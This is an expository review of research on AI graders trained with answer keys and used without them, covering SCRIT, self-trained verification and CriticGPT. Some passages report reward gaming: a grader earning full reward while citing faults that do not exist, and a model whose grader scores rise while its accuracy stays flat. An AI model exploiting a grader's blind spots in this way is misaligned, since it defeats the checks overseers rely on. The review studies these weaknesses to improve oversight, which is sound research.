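# Do graders trained with answer keys work on questions that have no answer key?

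## What an answer key does for a grader, and three ways of having none

AI graders are language models that judge answers. Companies and researchers use them to mark exams, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and supply the training signal for other models. Papers also call a grader a judge, critic, verifier or validator, and a person who grades exams is usually called a marker. Many AI graders learn with an answer key, meaning a final answer or worked solution known to be correct (papers often say "reference"), and then judge answers to questions for which no key is available. Transfer is improvement on a kind of question that the training did not cover. It is hard to measure for graders because, without a key, nobody can simply count the correct verdicts.

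A textbook physics question shows what an answer key does for a grader. It asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is the correct weight of the water but leaves out the air pressing down on the surface. The air adds about 24 million newtons, so the textbook's answer is 28 million newtons, almost seven times as large.

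Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark this answer without the textbook's solution. All five awarded the mark. On 13 of 1,151 school and textbook questions, including the pool question, all five graders gave full marks where the human markers gave zero. With the official solution in the prompt, the 13 fell to 2, and the pool question was no longer one of them, so at least one of the five now withheld the mark. With the solution, the graders only had to see that 4.2 million and 28 million were different, without working out the physics.

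We write g(question, answer, key) for a grader that sees the key and f(question, answer) for one that does not. Either may return a verdict, a mark or a critique, which is a written account of what is wrong, where the first error is and how to correct it. A grader counts as f if it sees no key when in use, even if it was trained with keys. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "reference-free" the same way.

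The gap between g and f can be wide. On 500 pairs of factual questions and answers, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.919 for a grader with the key and 0.645 for the same grader with neither the key nor any source text. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on right and on wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Part of the gain comes from simple matching, since a right answer tends to repeat the key.

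g is not infallible either. In the physics study, the key made one kind of mistake slightly more common. Cases where all five graders gave zero to an answer the markers had passed rose from 9 to 12, mostly because a sound answer used different rounding or wording. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also found that graders with references tended to be too strict. They made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones on 624 answers, mainly where the references were incomplete. A wrong key does more damage. When Yeadon and colleagues swapped in deliberately false solutions, the average error of the five graders' pooled marks rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes what seems to be the opposite problem, where graders disregard a supplied key that conflicts with facts they learned in training. Both findings can be true, because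 a model has probably memorised a well-known fact but probably not the force on the floor of a particular pool.

### How a key gets into training

Most of these graders are general language models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples until their output resembles those examples. One way to use an answer key is to show it to the model that writes the examples. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCRIT, a system in which a model writes critiques while it can see a correct solution, then learns to produce them without it. This is meant to stop what Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping, the tendency to approve a wrong solution step by step without finding an error.

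Another way is to use the key to label verdicts. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. Where answers are checkable, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the key. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, reward a grader whenever its "accept" or "reject" agrees with the key. On its own, this reward helped little. A bare verdict carries one bit of information, and a grader can get it right without finding the flaw. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, label individual errors instead. For each error that a model alleges in a wrong solution, they ask a grader with the key five times whether the error is real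 and serious, and keep it as a positive example if at least three of the five answers are yes.

Experts' marks can also take the place of the key. A proof has no final number to compare, and a right final number can come out of bad reasoning, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward for the grader's own score s′, when the expert's score is s, is

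$$R = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A grader that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5. Shao and colleagues point out that a grader can give a bad proof the correct low score while citing faults that do not exist, and still collect the full reward. To fix this, they added a second grader, trained on further expert marks, that checks whether the alleged faults exist.

They then used the grader as a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Developers use the scores to rank answers or to train another model, in this case one that writes proofs. A grader's mistakes matter more in this role than in marking, because the proof-writing model is rewarded for anything the grader wrongly accepts. Wu and Raghunathan saw something similar without training the model being graded. When a model repeatedly revised its work to satisfy an untrained grader, the grader's scores rose from round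 to round, but the share of correct answers stayed flat.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can make two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A grader that accepts everything is useless despite having perfect recall. If only 2% of answers are correct, a grader that rejects everything is also useless, despite being 98% accurate.

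Precision depends on the pile of answers as much as on the grader. Take a grader with a recall of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 answers from an easy source and then 1,000 from a hard one:

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Accepted answers to read per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 1.1 |
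| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16% | 6.4 |

The last column follows a formula that Nie, Ye and colleagues use for the cost of expert review. If p is the share of answers that are right, R the recall and F the false acceptance rate, an expert who reads everything the grader accepts will read, for each right answer,

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,R}$$

answers on average. As p shrinks, the false acceptance rate comes to dominate. Their remedy is to fix a small share of right answers that the grader may lose, say 5%, and under that limit to push the false acceptance rate as low as it will go.

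### Hidden, unsolved and open-ended questions

On a hidden-key question, someone has the answer but does not show it to the grader. In an experiment, that person is the experimenter, as when the five models marked the pool question blind. Keys are also withheld outside experiments. Durham University does not release the solutions to its physics exams, so Yeadon and colleagues had the question setters' marks for 771 exam answers but no solutions to put in a prompt.

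An unsolved question has a right answer that nobody yet knows. One example is how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7. The problem is one of 68 that *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) listed as open in August 2026. Some unsolved questions need no grader of the kind discussed here. If the solution is an object, such as a graph with some rare property, a program can test it. If the solution is a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a proof checker can verify it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only Lean proofs. But translating a correct argument into Lean may take a great deal of work, and a proof in ordinary prose still needs a reader.

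An open-ended question has many acceptable answers of differing quality and no single right one. Physics students at Durham write essays of about 300 words on subjects such as the debate between the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. Five experienced markers independently scored the same scripts, and their rankings were nearly unrelated. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

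Success is easiest to demonstrate on hidden-key questions, but success there is weak evidence about the other kinds. Somebody has already solved a hidden-key question, so the grader may be able to solve it too. It can then answer the question first and use its own answer as the key, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) recommended for mathematics. This fails on an unsolved question, where the grader's own answer is probably wrong too. Right answers to unsolved questions are also rare, so a grader that does well on exam questions can drop from the first row of the table to the second without getting any worse.

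Open-ended questions have no correct answer for a key to contain. A grader that has learned to look for the first false step has little to judge in an essay that is accurate but dull. In the physics study, the five models' pooled marks had a rank correlation of 0.696 with the setters' marks on the exam answers, but 0.088 with the human average on the essays. Some of that drop must be due to the human markers, since markers who barely agree with one another give a grader no stable ranking to match. But there is also evidence against the graders. When shown five sample scripts with their marks, they cut their average error on the essays from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, yet their rank correlation stayed near zero. They had learned where marks usually fall, which doesn't help them tell a good essay from a poor one.

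### Measuring transfer when nobody holds the answers

Experimenters usually treat questions with hidden keys as stand-ins for unsolved ones. They collect the grader's verdicts without showing it the key, then use the key to score them. How useful this test is depends on how well the stand-ins imitate unsolved questions. Nie, Ye and colleagues withheld both solutions and proof checkers, and deliberately chose weaker models as graders because the strongest ones might solve the problems and so make their own keys. But this meant testing models that nobody would choose to grade unsolved questions.

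Experts can also check the answers afterwards. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had an AI system screen candidate solutions to 700 problems listed as open, then passed the ones it accepted to human mathematicians. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with unsolved questions from the internet. Of the 91 accepted answers that people managed to check, 10 were correct. This measures precision but not recall, because nobody reads the rejected answers. Measuring both requires experts to read every answer. In the second round of First Proof, a project that uses research problems whose contributors had not published their solutions, two or three referees read each of 39 AI submissions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns their reports into a test for graders, with 24 agreed errors across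 16 proofs. The sample is small and leaves out every solution on which the referees disagreed, and those are presumably the hard ones to grade.

Agreement between graders is cheaper to measure and needs no answers, but it is also the easiest measure to misread. Five models from five companies agreed about the swimming pool. Models that learn from similar text can make the same mistake, and then their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Agreement matters more when there is no right answer. Comparative judgement, in which judges say which of two pieces of work is better, bases its whole scale on agreement.

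The remaining test is whether a grader's output is useful for further work. Wu and Raghunathan gave a model true verdicts on its solutions to hard mathematics problems and varied only the written feedback. Feedback from an untrained grader raised the final success rate by 5.2 percentage points over a bare "your solution appears to be incorrect", and feedback from their trained grader added another 3.2 points. Measuring the effect of feedback comes closer to what people want from a critique than counting verdicts does, but the experiment still needed an answer key to decide which final answers were right. For unsolved questions, the equivalent evidence comes late and one case at a time. An AI solver that used the grader of Nie, Ye and colleagues as its checker produced proofs of three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a large web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields,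 and experts have confirmed the proofs. We don't know how many of the three the solver would have proved with a worse grader.

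## SCRIT: a critic taught with reference solutions and used without them

Tang and colleagues built SCRIT on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chat model that Alibaba released in 2024. This model writes critiques with a correct solution in view, checks them, and then learns to produce them without the solution, so no critiques come from people or a stronger model.

### From 452,000 problems to 170,000 critiques

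The problems come from NuminaMath, a public collection of 860,000 mathematics problems from elementary to competition level. Its original solutions are unreliable, so Tang and colleagues had a specialised mathematics model solve the problems again, and kept an answer only if a reward model scored its solution above a threshold. This left 452,000 problems with an answer to grade against. People checked 100 of the machine-made answers and found about 85 correct.

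Seven models then solved each problem once, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct sorted the solutions into right and wrong by their final answers. Tang and colleagues kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, and capped how many solutions any one model could contribute. That left 665,000 solutions, half of them right. Each wrong solution got a randomly chosen right solution to the same problem as its reference, and each right solution got a different right one.

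One wrong solution makes the next part easier to follow. It comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, which describes the test set that the same group later used for SCRIT. The problem asks for the probability that three flips of a fair coin give fewer than two heads. The solution lists the eight outcomes, counts one with no heads, three with one head and three with exactly two, and answers 7/8. The right answer is 1/2, because "fewer than two" leaves out exactly two. With a correct solution in view, SCRIT's model would write its critique in four stages:

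1. It analyses the reference, noting the main concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls. For the coins, that means noting that only zero heads and one head count.
2. It goes through the other solution step by step and stops at the first error, which is the decision to count outcomes with exactly two heads.
3. It gives a verdict of right or wrong and the number of the first wrong step.
4. It writes a correction that keeps the steps before the error, replaces the rest and arrives at 1/2.

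Without the reference, the model tends to approve solutions without properly checking them, and it would probably approve every step of the coin solution through to its answer, 7/8. Tang and colleagues call the model the direct critic when it grades without a reference and the contrastive critic when it sees one.

With the reference in view, a critic can reject 7/8 because it does not match the 1/2 in the reference, without finding the mistake. Tang and colleagues saw critiques that approved every step and then suddenly rejected the final answer. The verdict was right, but nothing in the critique would help a reader without the reference reach it.

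SCRIT filters for this with self-validation. The direct critic reads the correction without the reference, and the critique is kept only if the direct critic finds no error in the correction. A correction that keeps the faulty count of seven and then gives 1/2 as the answer is inconsistent, so the direct critic has a decent chance of noticing. Of the 665,000 critiques, 342,000 passed. The filter is odd, though, because it relies on the same grader that approves solutions too readily, and it never compares the correction with the key. Some wrong corrections must get through, and some good ones must fail because the direct critic can't follow them.

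Tang and colleagues then balanced the numbers of right and wrong solutions, which left 170,000 examples. If balancing accounts for the whole reduction, about 85,000 of the 332,000 critiques of one kind of solution had passed, and about 257,000 of the 332,000 critiques of the other. They don't report which kind had fewer, but it was presumably the wrong solutions, because a critique of a wrong solution passes only if the model also produces a convincing new derivation.

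In the fine-tuning examples, the model sees the problem and the solution being graded, and learns to produce the step-by-step comments, the verdict and the correction. The examples omit the reference solution and the analysis from the first stage. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, the first version of the work, that this analysis is specific to the contrastive method of generating critiques. Training took one pass through the data and several hours on 32 graphics processors.

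### Scores with the key hidden

RealCritic has eight sets of questions, five in mathematics and three in science, all with known final answers. The grader never sees those answers. It must criticise a solution and correct it, and it gets credit only if the corrected answer is right. A correct verdict alone is not enough, which is sensible because a grader can give the right verdict with a poor analysis. Graduate students judged that this was true of 26% of the critiques they read by the untrained Qwen model.

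Another test uses solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that approves everything scores zero. Tang and colleagues allowed the grader to be one step off, but also required it to correct the solution successfully. They had seen the untrained model locate the error in a solution to a problem about handshakes and then change the total to 22, when the correct answer was 12.

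| Test | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions only | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| The untrained model's own solutions | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Finding the first error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The last column shows an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 for comparison. SCRIT nearly matched it on wrong solutions but remained far behind at finding the first error.

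A grader that changes nothing scores 50 on the balanced set. A model can also ignore the solution and just answer the question, and in Tang and colleagues' RealCritic runs, the untrained Qwen model got 64.0% of the same questions right that way. That is about as well as the trained grader did on the balanced set by critiquing solutions. It is also roughly the accuracy of the model's own solutions before any critique, so the trained grader's 62.9 in the third row is no improvement on leaving them unchanged. The two sets of runs differ by up to about a point where they overlap, so the small gaps here may be noise. The gains on wrong solutions and in F1 are too large to be noise.

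### Direct, contrastive and bug-injection critics

To separate the effect of the reference from that of practice at writing critiques, Tang and colleagues also trained on the direct critic's critiques of the same problems and solutions. With 170,000 examples, the contrastive critiques raised the average of the first three rows above, which measure correction, from 53.0 to 58.3, and the F1 score for error-finding from 37.8 to 45.1. With the direct critiques, the scores levelled off at around 55.1 and 38.7. Practice without any reference therefore gave about two-fifths of the gain in correction, but only about an eighth of the gain in error-finding. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reference matters, especially for locating the error.

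Self-validation also helped mainly with locating errors. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, removing it lowered the correction score by 0.8 points and F1 by 3.0.

The SCRIT experiments lack a control in which the critic is trained on critiques written with the solution to a different problem. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran this sort of control on models that learn to solve problems. Each model trained on its own answers, with feedback on every token from a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. The correct reference gave no consistent benefit, and on several mathematics tests another problem's solution worked better. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) likewise found that a Qwen model achieved much of its improvement without any reference. Solving is a different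 task from grading, and SCRIT's direct critic did fall well behind. But some of SCRIT's gain could still come from seeing any worked solution, even one to a different problem.

The third method in the comparison plants an error in a correct solution and has the model criticise the result. Its advantage is that the experimenter knows exactly which error the model should find. In SCRIT, the correction score with this method fell to 49.0, below that of the untrained model, and the F1 score was unstable. The planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables.

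That result is weak evidence about bug injection as people had practised it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing grader missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then used the description as an answer key when ranking competing critiques of the code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it in reinforcement learning to produce CriticGPT, a grader from the GPT-4 family. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Versions trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agree less about critiques when they have no reference bug.

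CriticGPT also produced one of the few early results on transfer beyond the training subject. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the figure was 6%.

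This is encouraging, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. A grader is supposed to pick out the worse answers, so CriticGPT deserves some credit for that figure. But the reviewers had also just read an argument against the answer, and CriticGPT sometimes alleged bugs that did not exist. Without an answer key, we can't tell how many of the problems were real.

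In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues did have an answer key, in the form of test suites for hard competition programming problems. They asked contractors to pick the working program from a pair, and critiques from an early version of the grader gave no significant help. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems at all, and the grader could not spot the bugs in the failed attempts. CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. For code, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, later rewarded the grader instead according to how well another model's corrections turned out.

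### From mathematics to science

Tang and colleagues claim that SCRIT generalises across subjects. Training on mathematics alone raised the critic's average score on balanced science questions from 52.8 to 61.4. All of these questions have answer keys, which were hidden from the critic, so the result doesn't directly show whether SCRIT works on unsolved or open-ended questions.

Most of the rise comes from MMLU-STEM, one of the three science sets, which has multiple-choice questions from many technical subjects. Its score rose from 42.1 to 64.7. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 85.2 to 90.1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it fell from 31.1 to 29.5, a difference of three questions out of 190 that is best read as no change. Without MMLU-STEM, the science average rises by less than two points.

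The untrained grader scored 42.1 on MMLU-STEM, which is worse than leaving every solution alone, although the same model gets 70.9% of these questions right when it simply answers them. Something about the critique task made it miss questions it could answer. RealCritic's instructions present every item as a "math problem" with a student solution, even the multiple-choice science, and all six models in the original RealCritic tests lost accuracy on MMLU-STEM when they criticised their own solutions. SCRIT's training seems to have repaired much of this. That is useful, but it looks more like the model recovering an ability it already had than learning to judge science.

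In mathematics itself, the average on balanced solutions rose by only 1.9 points, from 60.6 to 62.5. (The paper's comparison of subjects gives 60.2 and 64.5, but those figures match neither the scores on the individual sets nor the overall averages beside them.) Training on the subject being tested still helps a good deal. A separate model trained on just 10,000 critiques of science problems scored 67.4 in science, while the model trained on mathematics scored 61.4.

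The balanced scores also hide a trade-off. Each is an average over right and wrong solutions, so doubling it and subtracting the score from the test on wrong solutions estimates how often a right solution was still right after the grader had finished with it. For GPQA after training, this is 2 × 29.5 − 25.3, or about 34%. The two tests use different wrong solutions, so the estimates could be off by several points.

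| Question set | Wrong solutions repaired (%) | Right solutions still right (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.5 → 88.3 | 97 → 100 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 → 86.7 | 90 → 94 |
| MMLU-STEM | 27.4 → 50.7 | 57 → 79 |
| MATH (school competitions) | 51.1 → 66.0 | 93 → 85 |
| College Math | 27.6 → 32.6 | 74 → 68 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5 → 27.0 | 70 → 66 |
| Minerva Math | 15.7 → 23.4 | 79 → 68 |
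| GPQA | 16.3 → 25.3 | 46 → 34 |

After training, the grader corrected more wrong solutions on all eight sets, but on the last five it also seems to have turned more right solutions into wrong ones. If it has stopped approving solutions uncritically because it now understands the errors, it should improve in both columns, as it does in the first three rows. The other five rows look more like what we would expect if it had only become more willing to object.

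The critic may struggle on hard questions, where a grader would be most useful, because it gets the least practice on them. Self-validation passed 91.8% of the critiques on GSM8K problems but only 27.1% of those on Olympiad problems. From equal numbers of each, it would keep more than three times as many GSM8K critiques. The pass rate also fell as the seven models gave more distinct answers to a problem, a rough measure of difficulty, from 91.7% for the fewest answers to 15.5% for seven.

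More practice on hard problems might not fix this. In the runs with 10,000 examples, a mixed selection gave an F1 score of 40.2. Choosing the problems with the most disagreement lowered it to 38.1, and choosing those with the least raised it to 42.3. Tang and colleagues suggest that the concepts in simpler problems are better defined. Another possible reason is that the model could have written critiques of easy solutions without the reference.

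### What a grader can learn from a reference it never sees

Tang and colleagues do not discuss how far this kind of training could go, but the training objective itself implies a limit. Let x be a problem together with the solution being graded, r the reference, and c a critique. The teacher is the model with the reference in view, and it writes c with probability T(c | x, r). The student is the model without it, and it writes c with probability S(c | x). Let q(r | x) be the probability of each reference, given everything the student can work out from x. Fine-tuning makes the following quantity as small as it can:

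$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_r q(r\mid x)\sum_c T(c\mid x,r)\,\log S(c\mid x).$$

The student's probabilities do not depend on r, so the teacher's critiques can be averaged first:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_c \bar T(c\mid x)\,\log S(c\mid x), \qquad \bar T(c\mid x)=\sum_r q(r\mid x)\,T(c\mid x,r).$$

This is smallest when S equals the average, T̄. At best, then, the student learns the average of the critiques that the teacher would write over all the references that might be true, as far as the student can tell. (Self-validation changes which critiques go into the average, but the student still gets an average.)

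The same result is known from work on simulated agents, where a teacher may see a map that the student lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves it for agents that imitate a better-informed teacher, and gives an example with four doors. One door gives 1 point but needs a code that takes long practice to find. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always chooses the door that gives 2 points. A student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned the code and earned 1 point. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable".

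Mathematics differs from the doors example because the problem itself fixes the right answer, so a student with unlimited ability could always infer what the reference contains. The limit is what this particular model can work out. According to *RAIL* (2026), nothing is lost if the teacher's choice does not depend on the extra information once we know what the student sees. The critique of the coin solution comes close to meeting this condition, because anyone who looks hard at "exactly two heads" can see that it doesn't belong, and the student can learn to notice this. A critique that rejects 7/8 only because the reference has 1/2 fails the condition completely. Self-validation removes many critiques like this, which makes the remaining ones easier to learn from, but it does so partly by removing hard problems.

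Suppose the student can estimate that a solution has a 70% chance of agreeing with the reference. The best it can do under this training is to approve such solutions 70% of the time. If it has no evidence either way, it approves half, because half the solutions in its training set were right. Now suppose a grader judges perfectly whenever it can work out the reference and otherwise approves half of the solutions. If it can work out the reference for 90% of questions, its false acceptance rate is 5%. The rate rises to 35% if it can do so for 30% of questions, and to 50% if it can do so for none. In that last case, most of the solutions it approves would be wrong wherever right answers are rare.

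The way the model produces text can make this worse. Suppose the student has no way to judge a five-step solution, which has a 50% chance of being right and a 10% chance of having its first error at any given step. The chance that the teacher would object at the first step is 10%. If the teacher accepts each step, the chance of an objection at the next one rises, but only to 11% at the second step and 17% at the fifth. A student that samples its words in proportion to their probability will object to half of such solutions, but one that always writes the most likely continuation will rubber-stamp them all, even though its probabilities are correct.

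*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that fine-tuned models fall back on base rates like this. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to say whether an answer was factually correct. Half the training answers about facts the models knew were correct. The answers about facts they did not know were all correct in one version of the training and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, models from the first version drifted towards calling every answer correct, and models from the second towards calling every answer wrong. So the base rate that matters is the one among the unfamiliar training examples, which can differ from the overall rate.

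SCRIT's training data is split evenly between right and wrong solutions overall, but it probably leans towards wrong ones on the hardest problems. If only one of the seven models solved a problem, there is no second right solution to use as a reference for the first, so the problem supplies only critiques of wrong solutions, up to six of them. This would push the grader towards rejecting solutions to questions it cannot work out, which fits the estimated losses of right solutions on the harder test sets. Those losses are weak evidence, though, because the untrained model was already spoiling more than half of the right solutions on GPQA. Tang and colleagues do not report acceptance rates by difficulty, which would settle the matter.

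SCRIT's grader also cannot express doubt, because its verdict must be "right" or "wrong". In another experiment, Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often when the test questions were less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model gave that reply was no longer related to familiarity. An obvious source of such labels for SCRIT is the 323,000 critiques that failed self-validation, which Tang and colleagues discarded.

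## Self-trained verification: imitating a grader that can see the solution

SCRIT's grader learned by copying critiques that the same model had written while it could see a reference solution. When Wu and Raghunathan tried this kind of copying on harder problems, the grader did not get better at helping a solver. In their alternative, self-trained verification, the teacher is still a copy of the model that can see the solution. The student, which can't see it, now writes the feedback and learns from the teacher's assessment of each word.

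In one example, a sequence runs 1, 2, 3, up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. One solution took the plain average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The right answer is 1347, because each new average drops the oldest term, so the term 1 is used in only one average while the term 2020 is used in 2,020 of them. The untrained grader accepted 1010. The trained grader rejected it, and its feedback identified the plain average as the mistake.

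### Training on the student's own feedback

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, serves as both student and teacher. For each training problem, the student reads an attempted solution and writes a verdict with feedback. The teacher reads the same attempt, the reference solution and what the student has written so far, and gives its probabilities for the next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After training, only the student is used.

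As before, let x be a problem with its attempted solution and r the reference. S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a piece of feedback z. Training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{JS}\big(S(\cdot\mid x),\,T(\cdot\mid x,r)\big)-\lambda\,\Pr(\text{the student's verdict is right}).$$

The last term is a reinforcement-learning reward for verdicts that agree with the key, and λ sets its weight. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint M = (S + T)/2:

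$$\mathrm{JS}(S,T)=\tfrac12\sum_z S(z)\log\frac{S(z)}{M(z)}+\tfrac12\sum_z T(z)\log\frac{T(z)}{M(z)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the student's and teacher's probability distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap at all. If the only options are "correct" and "incorrect", and the student gives "correct" a probability of 90% while the teacher gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

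This objective changes how often the student accepts a solution when it is unsure. SCRIT's fine-tuning teaches a student to accept 70% of the solutions that seem to have a 70% chance of being right. If the teacher is always certain, the Jensen–Shannon divergence raises this to about 82%, and the verdict reward alone would raise it to 100%. The trained grader should therefore be more decisive than SCRIT's, without having any more information about which solutions are right.

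*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this limit for a closely related objective. Further training cannot remove the last part of the loss, which equals the information that the teacher's next word carries about the reference, given what the student can see. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that this remaining loss also harms the student by pushing it towards spurious links between problems and their references. In experiments cited by *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, informed teachers made reasoning models worse at solving problems, by up to a relative 17%.

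Some of the trained grader's feedback reads as if it were comparing the attempt with a solution it was not given. On a geometry problem, the feedback is that the right approach needs "coordinate geometry and vector analysis, which the student did not apply". On a problem about a slow watch, the feedback calls a total of 140 hours incorrect and then gives 140 hours as the correct total. Both verdicts were right, and Wu and Raghunathan chose these examples to show the grader's improvement. The untrained grader's feedback on the watch problem was worse, because it rejected the answer and then argued that the answer was correct.

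Wu and Raghunathan use one symbol for both the final answer and the reference solution, so we also don't know how much the teacher was shown. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares showing the teacher a full solution, only the answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem, but for models that solve problems. Wu and Raghunathan report no such comparison for their grader.

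### Why copying the teacher's feedback failed

Wu and Raghunathan's explanation is that a grader trained on the teacher's text ends up in unfamiliar situations as soon as it writes its own. In the sequence problem, a teacher that can see 1347 would probably object as soon as it reached the plain average, so its feedback would rarely contain a passage that approves this step and then retracts the approval. A student trained on that feedback gets little practice at recovering, so once it has approved the step, it is likely to approve the answer too. When the student writes the feedback, the teacher sees the mistaken approval and can raise the probability of "however" as the next word.

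*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in models that answer health questions. The teacher saw a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Training on the student's own answers raised the score from 0.169 before training to 0.215, while training on the teacher's answers lowered it to 0.154. But when the teacher saw a reference answer instead of a rubric, training on the student's own answers raised the score to only 0.172.

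It also matters which model wrote the solutions used in training. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), which studies agents that work through a command line, points out that a student model gets little practice on its own mistakes when it learns from a teacher checking the teacher's own work. Self-trained verification avoids this problem because its training attempts come from the same model that the grader will later help, whereas SCRIT's came from seven models.

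The comparison with copying is not fully controlled, though, because self-trained verification includes the verdict reward and the copying run apparently did not. Wu and Raghunathan don't report copying with the reward added or self-trained verification with it removed, and they don't claim that training on a model's own text is better in general.

Xie and colleagues also found evidence that imitation improves a grader's verdicts more than its advice. They had a model write critiques of code with the test results in view, then fine-tuned it to write them without the results. Its F1 score for telling working programs from broken ones, averaged over the two kinds, rose from 61.2 to 68.6. But when another model used these critiques to revise its programs, 8.36% of the revised programs passed, the same as with critiques from the untrained model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful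 revisions raised the pass rate to 11.76%, the same as when the untrained model wrote its critiques with the test results in view.

### Results on hard mathematics

The test problems come from DAPO, a public collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Wu and Raghunathan sorted them by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 32 attempts. The Hard set contains problems it solved less than 20% of the time, and the Hardest set contains those it never solved. They removed any test problem whose text embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a training problem, to keep out near-copies. About 150 problems remained in each set.

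For each problem, they ran 32 separate loops. In each loop, the solver writes a solution, and the grader either accepts it or gives feedback for another attempt, for up to 20 rounds. The table gives the percentage of final solutions that were correct. It includes the science results discussed below and, for comparison, results for a solver four times as large working without a grader.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B with untrained grader | Qwen3-8B with trained grader | Qwen3-32B alone |
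|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Hard | 20.6 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| Mathematics, Hardest | about 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Science, Hard | 11.4 | 42.4 | 25.1 |
| Science, Hardest | 2.1 | 21.0 | 8.9 |

(The 2.8 is inferred from the paper's statement that training roughly doubled the result. That can only refer to the Hardest set, since the gain on the Hard set is about a third.)

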